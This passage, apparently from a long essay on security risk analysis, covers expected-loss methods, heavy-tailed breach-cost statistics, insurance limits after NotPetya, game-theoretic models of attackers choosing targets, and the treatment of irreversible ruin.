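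Nobody can observe that something is impossible, so defining "insecure" to mean that a bad outcome *can* happen doesn't solve the problem. Mathematical proofs of security don't solve it either, because they rest on assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack will show a designer that she underestimated what attackers can do, but if she overestimates it, she may never find out and may keep paying for a defence she doesn't need.

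Herley's argument does not apply to claims with a time limit, which supports managing security by expected loss. An EPSS forecast covers 30 days and an ALE covers a year, so evaluators can collect many forecasts and check whether they were too high or too low.

Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called the argument "both true and not true". He agreed that people find it easier to demand another precaution than to argue for dropping one, but said they can still compare what different measures cost and achieve, even if this is often more an art than a science. One of his readers, Jeff Martin, gave an example of a precaution that had lapsed. He wrote that when self-spreading worms were common, firms rushed out patches almost overnight for the flaws that allowed them, but once worms became rare, firms returned to fixing those flaws on the regular schedule. Herley replied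 that he also wanted more discussion of outcomes, and he objected to letting an appeal to a "sufficiently motivated attacker" override evidence that a measure achieves nothing.

A stronger reply is that a possible flaw is evidence even if it proves nothing. How much it matters depends on how many people are looking for it. Suppose that each attacker who searches a system independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 5% with five attackers and above 99% with 500. The lack of past exploitation is therefore weak reassurance if attackers have only just begun searching.

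EPSS already uses evidence of this kind, since it treats published exploit code as a sign that attacks are more likely. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. On this view, a newly found flaw refutes somebody's claim to be secure. Neither point shows that the owner of a flawed system must fix the flaw before everything else. Herley is right that the owner still needs a way to rank it, which requires estimating who is searching for it and what they would gain.

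### What the method needs

Expected loss is a sound basis for a security budget when four conditions hold.

1. *Rates are stable.* Malavasi and colleagues warn that estimates from historical losses look backward and have trouble with a changing environment. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes one such change, a rise in published flaws as AI helps developers find bugs and people examine software they used to ignore. Better searching explains part of the rise, so it needn't mean that software is getting worse, but last year's count is a poor forecast of this year's repairs.

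2. *Losses are numerous and roughly independent.* An owner of 1,000 unconnected haulage firms, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, would lose about five firms a year, and $50,000 per firm would be a realistic allowance. If all 1,000 relied on one supplier whose failure would destroy them together, the expected loss could be the same, but the owner would lose nothing in most years and $10 billion in one. Gordon and Loeb say that they did not model correlated risks of this kind.

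3. *The mean is finite.* In the model that Malavasi and colleagues use, the chance of a loss greater than x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−τ) when x is large. If τ is below 1, the mean is infinite. The average of the recorded losses then never settles, however many cases investigators collect, and "loss per occurrence" has no true value for a manager to estimate.

4. *The firm can recover.* After a $40,000 theft, the haulage firm can change its passwords and improve its defences. KNP had insurance and still closed. A firm that closes in its third year never gets the later years over which its savings were supposed to outweigh its losses.

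## When a few events cause most of the loss

Expected loss is an average, so a manager can rely on it only if past losses settle around a stable figure. They may not if losses have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events make up a substantial share of the total. Knowing that most breaches are survivable then helps little in judging the overall risk, because most breaches contribute very little to it.

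### How an average can fail to exist

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a), for x above u

Here X is the size of a loss, u is the size above which the formula applies, and a is the tail exponent, which Malavasi and colleagues call τ. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

Sorting losses into bands of $10,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and so on shows how the exponent a affects the mean. If a is 1, each band contains a tenth as many losses as the band below, but the losses are ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. Since the formula has no largest loss, there are infinitely many bands and the mean is infinite. If a is 0.7, the number of losses falls only fivefold from one band to the next, so each band adds about twice as much as the one below. If a is 1.24, the number falls about seventeenfold, so each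 band adds a little over half as much as the one below, and the total is finite. For any a above 1, the mean is au/(a − 1).

An infinite mean doesn't require any single loss to be infinite, or even the typical loss to be large. If a is 0.7 and u is $10,000, half of all losses are below about $27,000. The trouble appears when somebody tries to average them. The largest of n losses is typically close to u × n^(1/a), which is about $270,000 among ten losses, $7 million among 100 and $190 million among 1,000. A few losses near the top dominate the total, so the total grows at the same rate:

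10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27

When the number of events grows 10 times, the total loss typically grows 27 times, so the average loss grows 2.7 times. A manager who saw the average rise this way might conclude that attacks were getting worse, when she had only seen more of them.

An infinite expected loss also makes defences difficult to compare, because a defence that halves it still leaves it infinite. A related problem arises in Martin Weitzman's theorem on catastrophic climate change.

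### How many records a breach exposes

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 events from 2000 to November 2008, mainly in the United States. It measures each event by the number of identities lost, meaning personal records such as credit card numbers and medical files. Above about 70,000 identities, the event sizes followed a Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest event, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million identities.

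The curve had much the same shape for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical organisations. It stayed stable while the number of events rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off. Maillart and Sornette concluded that the total number of lost identities would grow faster than the number of events, and that the internet would seem more and more dangerous even if breaches became no more frequent. Their conclusion assumes that the largest breaches have not yet reached an upper limit on their size.

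*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) combines two databases to examine breaches around the world from 2007 to April 2015. The 619 breaches known to exceed 50,000 records were about 7% of all events but accounted for about 99% of the records exposed. More than a third of the events had no recorded size, but the 99% share would change much only if some of those breaches were very large.

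They also found that the tail had become heavier, with the exponent falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. The number of large breaches per year barely changed over that period, so a manager who tracked only frequency would have missed the heavier tail.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, traced the worsening to outside hackers. Their data covered 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records each, from 2005 to September 2017. When they fitted the Pareto curve to 50 hacking breaches at a time, the exponent fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Lost equipment, accidental disclosure and theft by insiders showed no comparable trend.

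### How much money a breach costs

Breach costs can have a lighter tail than record counts, because large breaches cost less per record. If cost is proportional to the number of records raised to a power k, and the tail exponent for records is a, then the tail exponent for cost is a/k. The 2019 paper by Wheatley and colleagues cites two estimates of k. Jacobs put it at 0.76 in 2014, using breaches of up to 100,000 records, and Romanosky put it at 0.3 in 2016, using data that included much larger breaches.

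With a record exponent of 0.7, Jacobs's estimate of k gives a cost exponent of 0.92, which makes the mean cost infinite, while Romanosky's gives 2.3, which makes it finite. With a record exponent of 0.35, closer to the recent hacking data, the cost exponents are 0.46 and about 1.2, so the mean is again infinite under Jacobs's estimate and finite under Romanosky's. Whether the mean is finite therefore depends on which estimate is right for the very largest breaches. Romanosky's is better supported because his data included some of them.

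Direct evidence on financial losses suggests the opposite. In the commercial loss data that Malavasi and colleagues used, 719 malicious breaches had a median loss of $0.53 million and a mean of $24.94 million, 47 times as high. The less costly half accounted for at most about 1% of the total loss. Across most types of event and most industries, the typical estimate of the tail exponent was below 0.5, which implies an infinite mean.

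Those figures cover breaches for which the loss and the victim's revenue and number of employees became public. If courts and regulators publicise large losses more readily than small ones, the typical unpublicised breach costs far less than $0.53 million. Neither the median nor the mean is a good estimate of a firm's next loss.

### The case for a finite mean

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a less alarming conclusion from 2,253 American breaches over about ten years. They tested more than 20 distributions, including the Pareto, and rejected all but the lognormal, in which the logarithm of breach size follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution can have a very heavy tail, but its mean is always finite.

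Edwards and his co-authors found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches, and attributed the apparent worsening to the large swings that a heavy tail produces. This seems to contradict the falling exponents, but they modelled breaches of every size, whereas Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette used only the largest. A change confined to the top few per cent could be hard to see in a model of all breaches. Edwards and his co-authors also note that their largest breaches deviate from the lognormal curve, which weakens the case for using it to predict extreme events.

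In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz examined complaints to the French gendarmerie from July 2015 to April 2019. About 61,000 complaints stated an amount of money, with a median of €522 and a mean of €3,477. Above roughly €10,000, their preferred method gave a tail exponent of 1.24, which implies a finite mean. These data are a poor reference class for an attack on a multinational firm, because most complaints concerned fraud and the victims were mostly individuals, who have less to lose than a large company.

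A more general argument for a finite mean is that every real loss has a cap. Thieves can't steal more records than exist, and the owners of the haulage firm can't lose more than the $10 million their business is worth. A cap makes the mean finite whatever the exponent, but the mean then depends heavily on the size of the cap. With an exponent of 0.7 and a smallest loss of $10,000, the mean is about $240,000 if the cap is $10 million and about $2.1 million if the cap is $10 billion. The haulage firm's owners know their cap, but an insurer or a government responsible for thousands of firms may not.

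Estimating a cap on breach size from past events is risky. In their 2016 paper, Wheatley and colleagues found strong statistical evidence of a maximum of about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half over five years. The data that Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette collected two years later included a breach of 3 billion records. Some maximum surely existed, but the largest breaches seen by 2015 were a bad guide to it.

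### Why more data rarely settle the question

A lognormal curve and a Pareto curve can look almost identical where investigators have many cases. One example is a lognormal curve with the same median and mean as the 719 malicious breaches, paired with a Pareto curve that has an exponent of 0.7 and matches it at $10 million.

| Loss above | Chance, lognormal | Chance, Pareto |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10 million | 14.5% | 14.5% |
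| $100 million | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| $1 billion | 0.33% | 0.58% |
| $100 billion | 0.0006% | 0.023% |

Among 719 breaches, the lognormal curve predicts about two losses above $1 billion and the Pareto curve about four. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. At $100 billion, the Pareto probability is nearly 40 times the lognormal one, but even if the Pareto curve is right, a database that gains 60 breaches a year would record a loss that large only about once every 70 years on average. Only the lognormal curve has a finite mean, and the breaches recorded in the meantime are unlikely to show which curve is correct.

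For hacking breaches since 2014, Wheatley and colleagues found that a lognormal curve and a capped Pareto curve fitted the data equally well, and that both fitted better than an uncapped Pareto curve.

The estimated exponent also depends on the method. For the French complaints, the preferred estimate of 1.24 has a narrow range of 1.21 to 1.26. Dacorogna and colleagues also report two other estimates of the same tail, whose ranges convert to exponents of about 0.97 to 1.08 and 0.73 to 1.8. Both ranges include values below 1, so the same complaints are compatible with an infinite mean. The preferred method fits the largest complaints better, which is a reason to favour its estimate, but its narrow range doesn't capture all the uncertainty.

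Mistakes in the records can also affect the tail. Dacorogna and his co-authors checked the 1,100 largest complaints by hand and found that most of the errors were missing decimal points, which could turn a €500.00 fraud into a €50,000 one. A few such errors would hardly change an average over tens of thousands of cases, but a tail estimate may depend on a few hundred.

An average taken from a few years of losses is likely to miss the events that contribute most to the total, even though the evidence doesn't establish that the mean cost of a cyber event is infinite. A manager can use such an average to compare defences against password theft, where losses are frequent and fairly small, but she shouldn't use it to decide how much money to set aside for the worst case.

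### NotPetya and the limits of insurance

A large loss can come from one huge breach or from a single attack that hits many firms at once, as NotPetya did in June 2017. This destructive program entered through an update to tax software widely used in Ukraine, then spread by itself through connected networks and left computers unusable. Its victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck. An insurer could reasonably have thought these companies faced separate risks because they were in different industries and on different continents.

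This was a *correlated failure*, in which many parts of a system fail at once from a shared cause. Wheatley and colleagues point out in a 2019 paper that an analyst can treat a breach at a shared supplier as one event or as a set of linked events at its customers. If a database lists the customers separately and omits the link, one enormous loss looks like many moderate ones, and the tail looks lighter than it is.

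Insurance normally works by pooling. If 100 firms face independent losses with a light tail, the average loss per firm has a tenth of the spread of one firm's loss, so the insurer can charge each firm slightly more than its expected loss and be fairly confident of covering the claims. Pooling fails when losses are correlated. Suppose an insurer covered the 1,000 haulage firms described earlier, which all rely on one supplier, and charged each firm its expected loss. If the supplier failed, the claims would equal 200 years of premiums.

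Pooling can fail even when the losses are independent. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares how the average loss behaves as an insurer takes on more customers. In its example with a tail exponent of 1, the spread of the average stays the same however many customers join. With an exponent of 0.5, the spread grows in proportion to their number, so 100 customers make the average 100 times as variable. The paper also proves that, for a family of distributions with exponents below 1, dividing a portfolio among more independent risks makes its extreme losses worse. These distributions idealise insurance claims because they are symmetric, treating gains and losses alike. But pooling also makes losses worse in the one-sided Pareto case, because the average grows with the number of customers. At an exponent of 0.7, an insurer with ten times as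 many customers typically pays out 2.7 times as much per customer.

Pal and his co-authors argue that the problem persists even when losses have a cap. That can be true only while the pool is small compared with the cap, because the average of independent, capped losses must stabilize as the pool grows. Still, an insurer could go bankrupt long before its pool grew large enough for that to happen.

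Dacorogna and colleagues explain that when the exponent is 1 or less, reinsurers, which insure other insurers, offer only limited cover to keep their own expected loss finite. The rest of the loss falls on others.

Insurers can also exclude whole categories of event. After Western governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, some of Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing clauses that excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in Merck's favour in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, had told its insurers that standalone cyber policies must exclude war and state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Such a policy covers ordinary crime but may not cover an attack that disables much of the economy.

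These exclusions also affect the statistics, because a loss that a policy doesn't cover may never appear among the paid claims. Claims data like Verizon's are therefore evidence that ordinary insured losses are survivable, but weaker evidence that all cyber losses are.

### Why extinction is not on the same curve

The heavy tail in breach sizes doesn't imply that a catastrophe for humanity lies somewhere along the Pareto curve. The curve measures stolen records, so even if we extend it past the largest recorded breach, it ends when thieves have stolen every record. That would be a disaster for privacy, but it wouldn't kill everyone.

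The likely cause of the heavy tail is another reason to doubt the extrapolation. Maillart and Sornette attribute the tail largely to the sizes of organisations, because a few are far larger than the rest and the largest possible breach grows faster than the number of employees. Once intruders are inside, taking many records seems to be about as easy as taking a few. If this explanation is right, the exponent mostly reflects how unevenly data is spread across organisations, and it provides no estimate of how likely an attack is to disable a power grid, let alone end human life.

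In their 2019 study, Wheatley and colleagues leave attacks on critical infrastructure out of their breach model. They write that no cyber-catastrophe costing more than 1% of a region's GDP had yet happened, and they call the frequency of such events "deeply uncertain". Anyone who thinks an attack could cause human extinction has to explain how and estimate the probability of each step. The same applies to an argument about advanced AI, even if losses from recorded AI incidents also turn out to have a heavy tail.

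## Attackers who choose where to strike

Fitting a heavy- or light-tailed curve to past losses assumes that whatever produced them will carry on as before. Whether attackers do so depends partly on the defences they face and what they know. If every haulier bought two-step login, thefts with stolen passwords would fall, and some thieves would switch to tricking accounts clerks by phone. If somebody published a tool for finding flaws in the hauliers' booking software, a kind of attack that had never happened could become common within weeks. In either case, last year's count, though accurate, would describe conditions that no longer held.

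### One flaw among a thousand parts

Suppose a system has 1,000 components, each with an independent 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that would let an intruder in. An attacker who tries one component at random succeeds 0.1% of the time. An attacker who can examine them all succeeds unless every component is sound:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Most real attackers fall between these two. If an attacker examines k components and has a chance s of recognising each flaw he looks at, he succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001s)^k.

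| Components examined | Spots every flaw | Spots half | Spots a tenth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 9.5% |

Ten times the skill raises an attacker's chance of success about as much as ten times the budget. If a tool let an unskilled attacker check 1,000 components on a budget that would otherwise cover ten, his chance would rise from 0.1% to 9.5% with no change in the system.

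A record of failed attacks may be a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who chooses where to strike. Suppose 200 opportunists each try a different one of a system's 1,000 components and all fail, which has an 82% chance of happening. Those 200 components are sound, but an expert who can examine the other 800 still has a 55% chance of getting in.

Unlike in the example of the ten weak passwords, partial repair helps here because nobody knows whether any flaw exists. A defender who makes 900 of the components flawless cuts the expert's chance of success from 63% to 9.5%.

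The calculation also assumes that flaws are independent. If all the components run the same code, either all of them are flawed or none is, and the expert succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the same as the random prober. The 63% figure applies only if someone is searching for flaws, so it matters whether an AI system's training involves an adversary.

### When one flaw is not enough

A defender can design a system so that an intruder has to exploit several flaws. If the haulage firm has protected backups, a gang that guesses a password can get into the network, but it must also get into the backups to destroy the business.

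Suppose an intruder has to get through three layers, each with 1,000 components like those above. If the layers fail independently, an expert who can examine every component succeeds 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 25%, of the time, compared with 63% against a single layer. An attacker who can examine only 100 components in each layer succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.5% against a single layer. Extra layers therefore reduce the success rate by a larger factor when the attacker can examine fewer components.

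The three layers help much less if one mistake can open them all. If there is a 5% chance that a stolen administrator's password gets an intruder through all three, even the attacker with the small budget succeeds about 5% of the time, almost always by using that password.

Detection can help by cutting a search short. Suppose there is only one layer, but each time the expert examines a component without finding a flaw, there is a 1% chance that the defender notices and shuts him out for good. His chance of success drops from 63% to about 9%. Detection works only if he has to search the defender's live system, because the defender can't notice him if he buys the same software and studies it at home.

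### Other people's weak links

The weakest part of a system may belong to somebody else. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with an island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, so the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Residents have less reason to rely on their neighbours' work than with most shared goods, because anyone who skimps can lower his own protection too. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch. The economist Hal Varian later applied this reasoning to computer systems, where the participant who gains least from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone.

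Suppose three firms share a network and would choose protection levels of 10, 8 and 3 if each decided alone. The network's level will be no higher than 3. The firm that wants 10 would do better to help pay for the third firm's security than to spend more on its own.

Firms can also spend too much on security. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models owners who each protect a separate target from an attacker who will strike only one. Each owner gains by making the attacker go elsewhere, so together they spend more than a single owner of all the targets would. Bier suggests that security measures at the US Postal Service may have pushed some risk onto private carriers such as Federal Express. She notes that protection against computer viruses instead shields other users, who may then spend too little themselves.

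If two-step login at one haulier sends thieves to a rival, the first firm's recorded thefts fall by the full number it avoided, but the industry's total may hardly change.

### What a defence does to the attacker

In Bier's basic model, the attacker can see the defences. He multiplies each target's value to him by his chance of success there, and attacks the target with the highest result. Suppose he values target 1 at 10 and target 2 at 6, with a 50% chance of success at each. He attacks target 1, since 5 is more than 3. If the defender cuts the attacker's chance of success at target 1 to 20%, the attacker switches to target 2, since 3 is more than 2.

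That can leave the defender worse off. If she would lose $4 million at target 1 and $10 million at target 2, her expected loss rises from $2 million to $5 million. Bier concludes that a target can be too secure, and that occasional small attacks may indicate a successful defence. A manager who looked only at frequency might respond to those attacks by strengthening the target that was drawing attackers away from a more valuable one.

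The attacker can also change how hard he tries. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) shows that stronger defences can lead him to put in more effort, to make up for his lower chance of success, or to put in less, because attacking is no longer worthwhile. Both responses appear in a simple version of the paper's model. Let the chance of damage be a/(a + d + 1), where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defence. Damage is worth 16 to him, and each unit of effort reduces his payoff by 1.

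| Defence | His best effort | Actual chance of damage | Chance if effort stayed at 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 43% |
| 8 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 16% |

A defender who assumes that the attacker's effort will stay the same overestimates the benefit of a moderate defence and underestimates that of a very strong one. Zhuang and Bier offer their model for qualitative insight because its inputs are hard to estimate, so the table is not a forecast.

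### The bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security's attempt to rank biological weapons led to a dispute over whether ordinary probability methods work for such attackers. The department's 2006 assessment covered 28 disease agents, including an engineered, drug-resistant form of anthrax. Analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from a terrorist's decision to attack to the consequences. Experts estimated a probability for each branch, including the terrorists' choice of pathogen and target, and the analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path.

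The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) identified mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic questions about how to model terrorists' behaviour.

Five members of the review committee argued the last point further in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon, multiplied these by the number of deaths, and judged the risk insignificant.

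It is a mistake to treat an attacker's choice as random, although a small product of probabilities can be correct, since a rare disaster should have a small probability. Suppose terrorists could combine any of ten targets with any of ten weapons, and that one combination would kill 3,000 people while each of the other 99 would kill 30. Experts who thought every combination equally likely would expect about 60 deaths from an attack, but a group that knew which combination was deadliest and wanted to kill as many people as possible would choose it and kill 3,000.

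Parnell and his co-authors recommended models that calculate the attacker's best action instead of relying on experts' estimates of how likely each action is. In one such model, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then uses what she has built to limit the damage.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, examined the criticism and took a more favourable view of probabilistic methods. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough in so new a field. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, calculated as:

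risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequence

They saw no fundamental difference between assigning a probability to a terrorist's action and assigning one to an earthquake or a mechanical failure, because every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows.

### Rankings that change the risk

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, used invented examples to argue against that last claim. Gerald Brown had sat on the review committee, so their article isn't an independent assessment of the committee's work, but readers can check the examples.

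In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to work, so he carries out the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they rank highest will never happen. A different attacker has no idea what will work, so he tries whichever attack the defender thinks is most likely to succeed. His choice makes the defender's ranking accurate, but it would make a random ranking just as accurate.

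Keeping the ranking secret would stop both effects, but a defender can still make mistakes if the attacker knows something she doesn't. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

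Both groups succeed about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly use it, so a defender who sees only that row will guard against A. If better defences against A pushed everyone to B, and each group kept its current success rate with B, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. The weak point in this estimate is the elite attackers' 91% success rate with B, which is based on 11 attacks. They may have used B only when conditions were unusually favourable, in which case they would succeed less often if they always used it.

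### Two ports

Brown and Cox's most useful example has two possible targets, A and B, which could be port cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success at A and a 60% chance at B. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. She can guard one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split her budget, which cuts the deaths at either port to 200,000.

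If the attacker learns nothing more, he chooses B. Guarding B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), and splitting the budget saves 480,000, so the defender should guard B.

Now suppose that he can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and then he goes ahead. Otherwise he attacks A and succeeds 30% of the time. Guarding B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves more:

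0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The attacker might also be able to research both ports. Brown and Cox assume that he then attacks A if both attacks would work and does nothing if neither would. A defender who doesn't know how much the attacker can find out has three possible pairs of attack probabilities to consider. Brown and Cox use the term *uncertainty set* for all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. The table gives the expected deaths under each defence, calculated from their figures.

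| He can research | Chance he attacks A / B | Guard A | Guard B | Split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither port | 0% / 100% | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 40% / 60% | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both ports | 30% / 42% | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

They recommend *robust optimization*, which means choosing the defence with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the uncertainty set. The worst-case expected losses are 612,000 lives for guarding A, 342,000 for guarding B and 144,000 for splitting the budget, so the defender should split it. Unlike maximin, robust optimization still uses the 30% and 60% chances of success and takes the worst case only over what the defender can't estimate. However, if the attacker can research neither port, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B.

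An attacker who can research both ports attacks less often but causes more expected deaths. He attacks only when he will succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, up from 60% when he can research neither port. With no extra defence, expected deaths would rise from 600,000 to 720,000. Brown and Cox say that the risk is lowest when he can research both ports, since only then might he decide not to attack at all, which is true of the number of attacks but misleading about the harm.

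The dispute continued in the journal's letters. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) is a reply to Ezell. According to Brown and Cox, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. They answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

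But a defender can estimate how likely the attacker is to have that knowledge. If he can research either B or neither port, guarding B has the lower expected loss whenever she thinks the chance that he can research neither is above 37.5%. The defender can therefore use expected loss to choose sensibly between the two ports once her model includes the attacker's research, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model it. Their criticism succeeds against a single "probability of attack" that leaves out how the attacker will decide, but it doesn't show that probabilities are useless against people who make plans.

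### Concentrating or spreading a defence

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how to divide a budget among several sites when the benefit at each site is linear in spending. The defender should concentrate the money where it has the greatest impact if the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if an attacker chooses where to strike. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

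Suppose the haulage firm has three depots, and a disaster would cost $600,000 at A, $500,000 at B and $400,000 at C. The firm has $60,000 to spend on protection, and each $1,000 spent at a depot reduces the damage there by $5,000. The yearly chance of a flood is 10% at A and 5% at both B and C. An arsonist, by contrast, would compare all three depots and burn the one where he could do the most damage.

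| Spending on A / B / C | Yearly flood damage avoided | Damage by arsonist |
|---|---:|---:|
| $60,000 / $0 / $0 | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| $40,000 / $20,000 / $0 | $25,000 | $400,000 |
| $24,000 / $20,000 / $16,000 | $21,000 | $480,000 |

Putting all the money into A is best against floods but leads the arsonist to attack B. The split in the middle row is best against him because it limits him to $400,000 of damage at any depot. C gets nothing even under this policy. The split in the last row is proportional to the possible damage and isn't the best choice against either threat.

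Spreading defences across targets stops being useful when there are too many similar ones. If a country has 1,000 bridges and each costs $1 million to protect, protecting them all costs $1 billion. If a single attack would cause a $100 million loss, that is ten times the loss it would prevent. Protecting only a few bridges just sends the attacker to the others. Bier proves more generally that as the number of indistinguishable targets grows, the best policy is eventually to defend none of them. Defending individual targets is worth the money only if a fairly small number of them stand out.

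Zhuang and Bier point out that this objection applies to hardening many separate targets, but not to measures such as intelligence or border security, which work no matter which target the attacker chose.

### When past frequencies are still a good guide

Frequencies are most informative when there are many attackers, their incentives are stable and they rarely look for new methods. Password theft meets these conditions fairly well. Thousands of criminals try it, so one gang's change of plan has little effect on the total. The money they can make changes slowly, and most use methods that already work. The haulage firm can reasonably expect next year's thefts to resemble last year's, until it or its competitors change their defences.

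Even determined attackers follow patterns that can help analysts estimate risk. *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space And Time?*, an analysis of attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004, found that terrorists were more likely to strike places that were easy to reach from their bases and close to symbolic centres of government. A long period without an attack was a sign of lower risk in most places, but of higher risk in important ones such as national and regional capitals. An analyst who applied one rule about quiet periods to every place would therefore have been wrong about the capitals, where an attack might matter most.

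Frequencies are much less useful for predicting a change. Brown and Cox, replying to Ezell, quote an evaluation of a US defence project that tried to forecast political crises. Simple models that relied heavily on the previous period's events came close to the project's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. But a model that used only past events would miss every new outbreak of conflict, because it could only predict that current conditions would continue.

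A manager who relies on past counts therefore needs to track how much effort searching takes attackers, as well as how often attacks succeed. Nuclear regulators state their assumptions about attackers in a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. Most firms rely on an unstated assumption that attackers won't bother to look closely. If software could collect the names of a million people's dogs with almost no effort, the password of Florêncio and Herley's bank customer would become dangerous before any theft appeared in the statistics.

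## Losses that cannot be undone and rules for deciding about them

If the haulage firm's manager misjudges how often thieves will steal passwords, the firm loses some money and she corrects her estimate the next year. She can't learn this way from an attack that closes the firm, because the firm won't be there to use the corrected estimate. Some writers think such losses need their own decision rule. Others think expected loss handles them well enough, provided the analyst counts everything that ruin takes away.

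### Ruin over many years

A small yearly chance of ruin grows into a large one if people run it for long enough. When the chance is p in every year, the chance of ruin at some point in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 0.1% yearly chance of ruin gives about a 9.5% chance over a century, and a 1% yearly chance gives about 63%. If the yearly chance is p, the average wait for ruin is 1/p years, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% and 100 years at 1%.

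An analyst who looks at one year at a time can miss most of the expected loss from a risk of destruction. Suppose a town could make every year 5% better for its residents by accepting a rise in its yearly chance of destruction from 0.1% to 0.2%. Within a single year, the residents gain 5% of a year's welfare and lose an extra 0.1% in expectation. But the change also cuts the town's expected future from 1,000 years to 500. If later years count as much as early ones, the expected total welfare falls from 1,000 years' worth at the current level to 525, even with the 5% improvement.

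A gambler's expected wealth can grow even as his ruin becomes almost certain. Suppose he repeatedly stakes everything he has on a bet with a 60% chance of tripling his money and a 40% chance of losing it all. His expected wealth grows by 80% with each bet, so after ten bets it is about 357 times what he started with, but the chance that he has any money left is only 0.6%. The average is high because the rare gambler who wins all ten bets holds 59,049 times his original stake, which doesn't help those who went broke. Economists usually deal with this by averaging what the money is worth to the gambler instead of the money itself. By that measure, he should refuse the bet if losing everything is bad enough.

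The century figures assume that the yearly chance of ruin is known and never changes. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that ruin ever happens is only about 18%. If an analyst thinks the true yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2%, her estimate for next year is 1%, but her estimate for the century is about 43%, compared with 63% for a known, constant 1% chance.

It also matters who is ruined. KNP's closure was irreversible for the company, but it was an ordinary loss for the British economy because other hauliers could carry the freight. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to make up for the loss.

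### Paying to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility changes a decision, even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) gives the simplest version. A landowner can develop a tract of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and its later benefits are uncertain now but will be known before the second decision.

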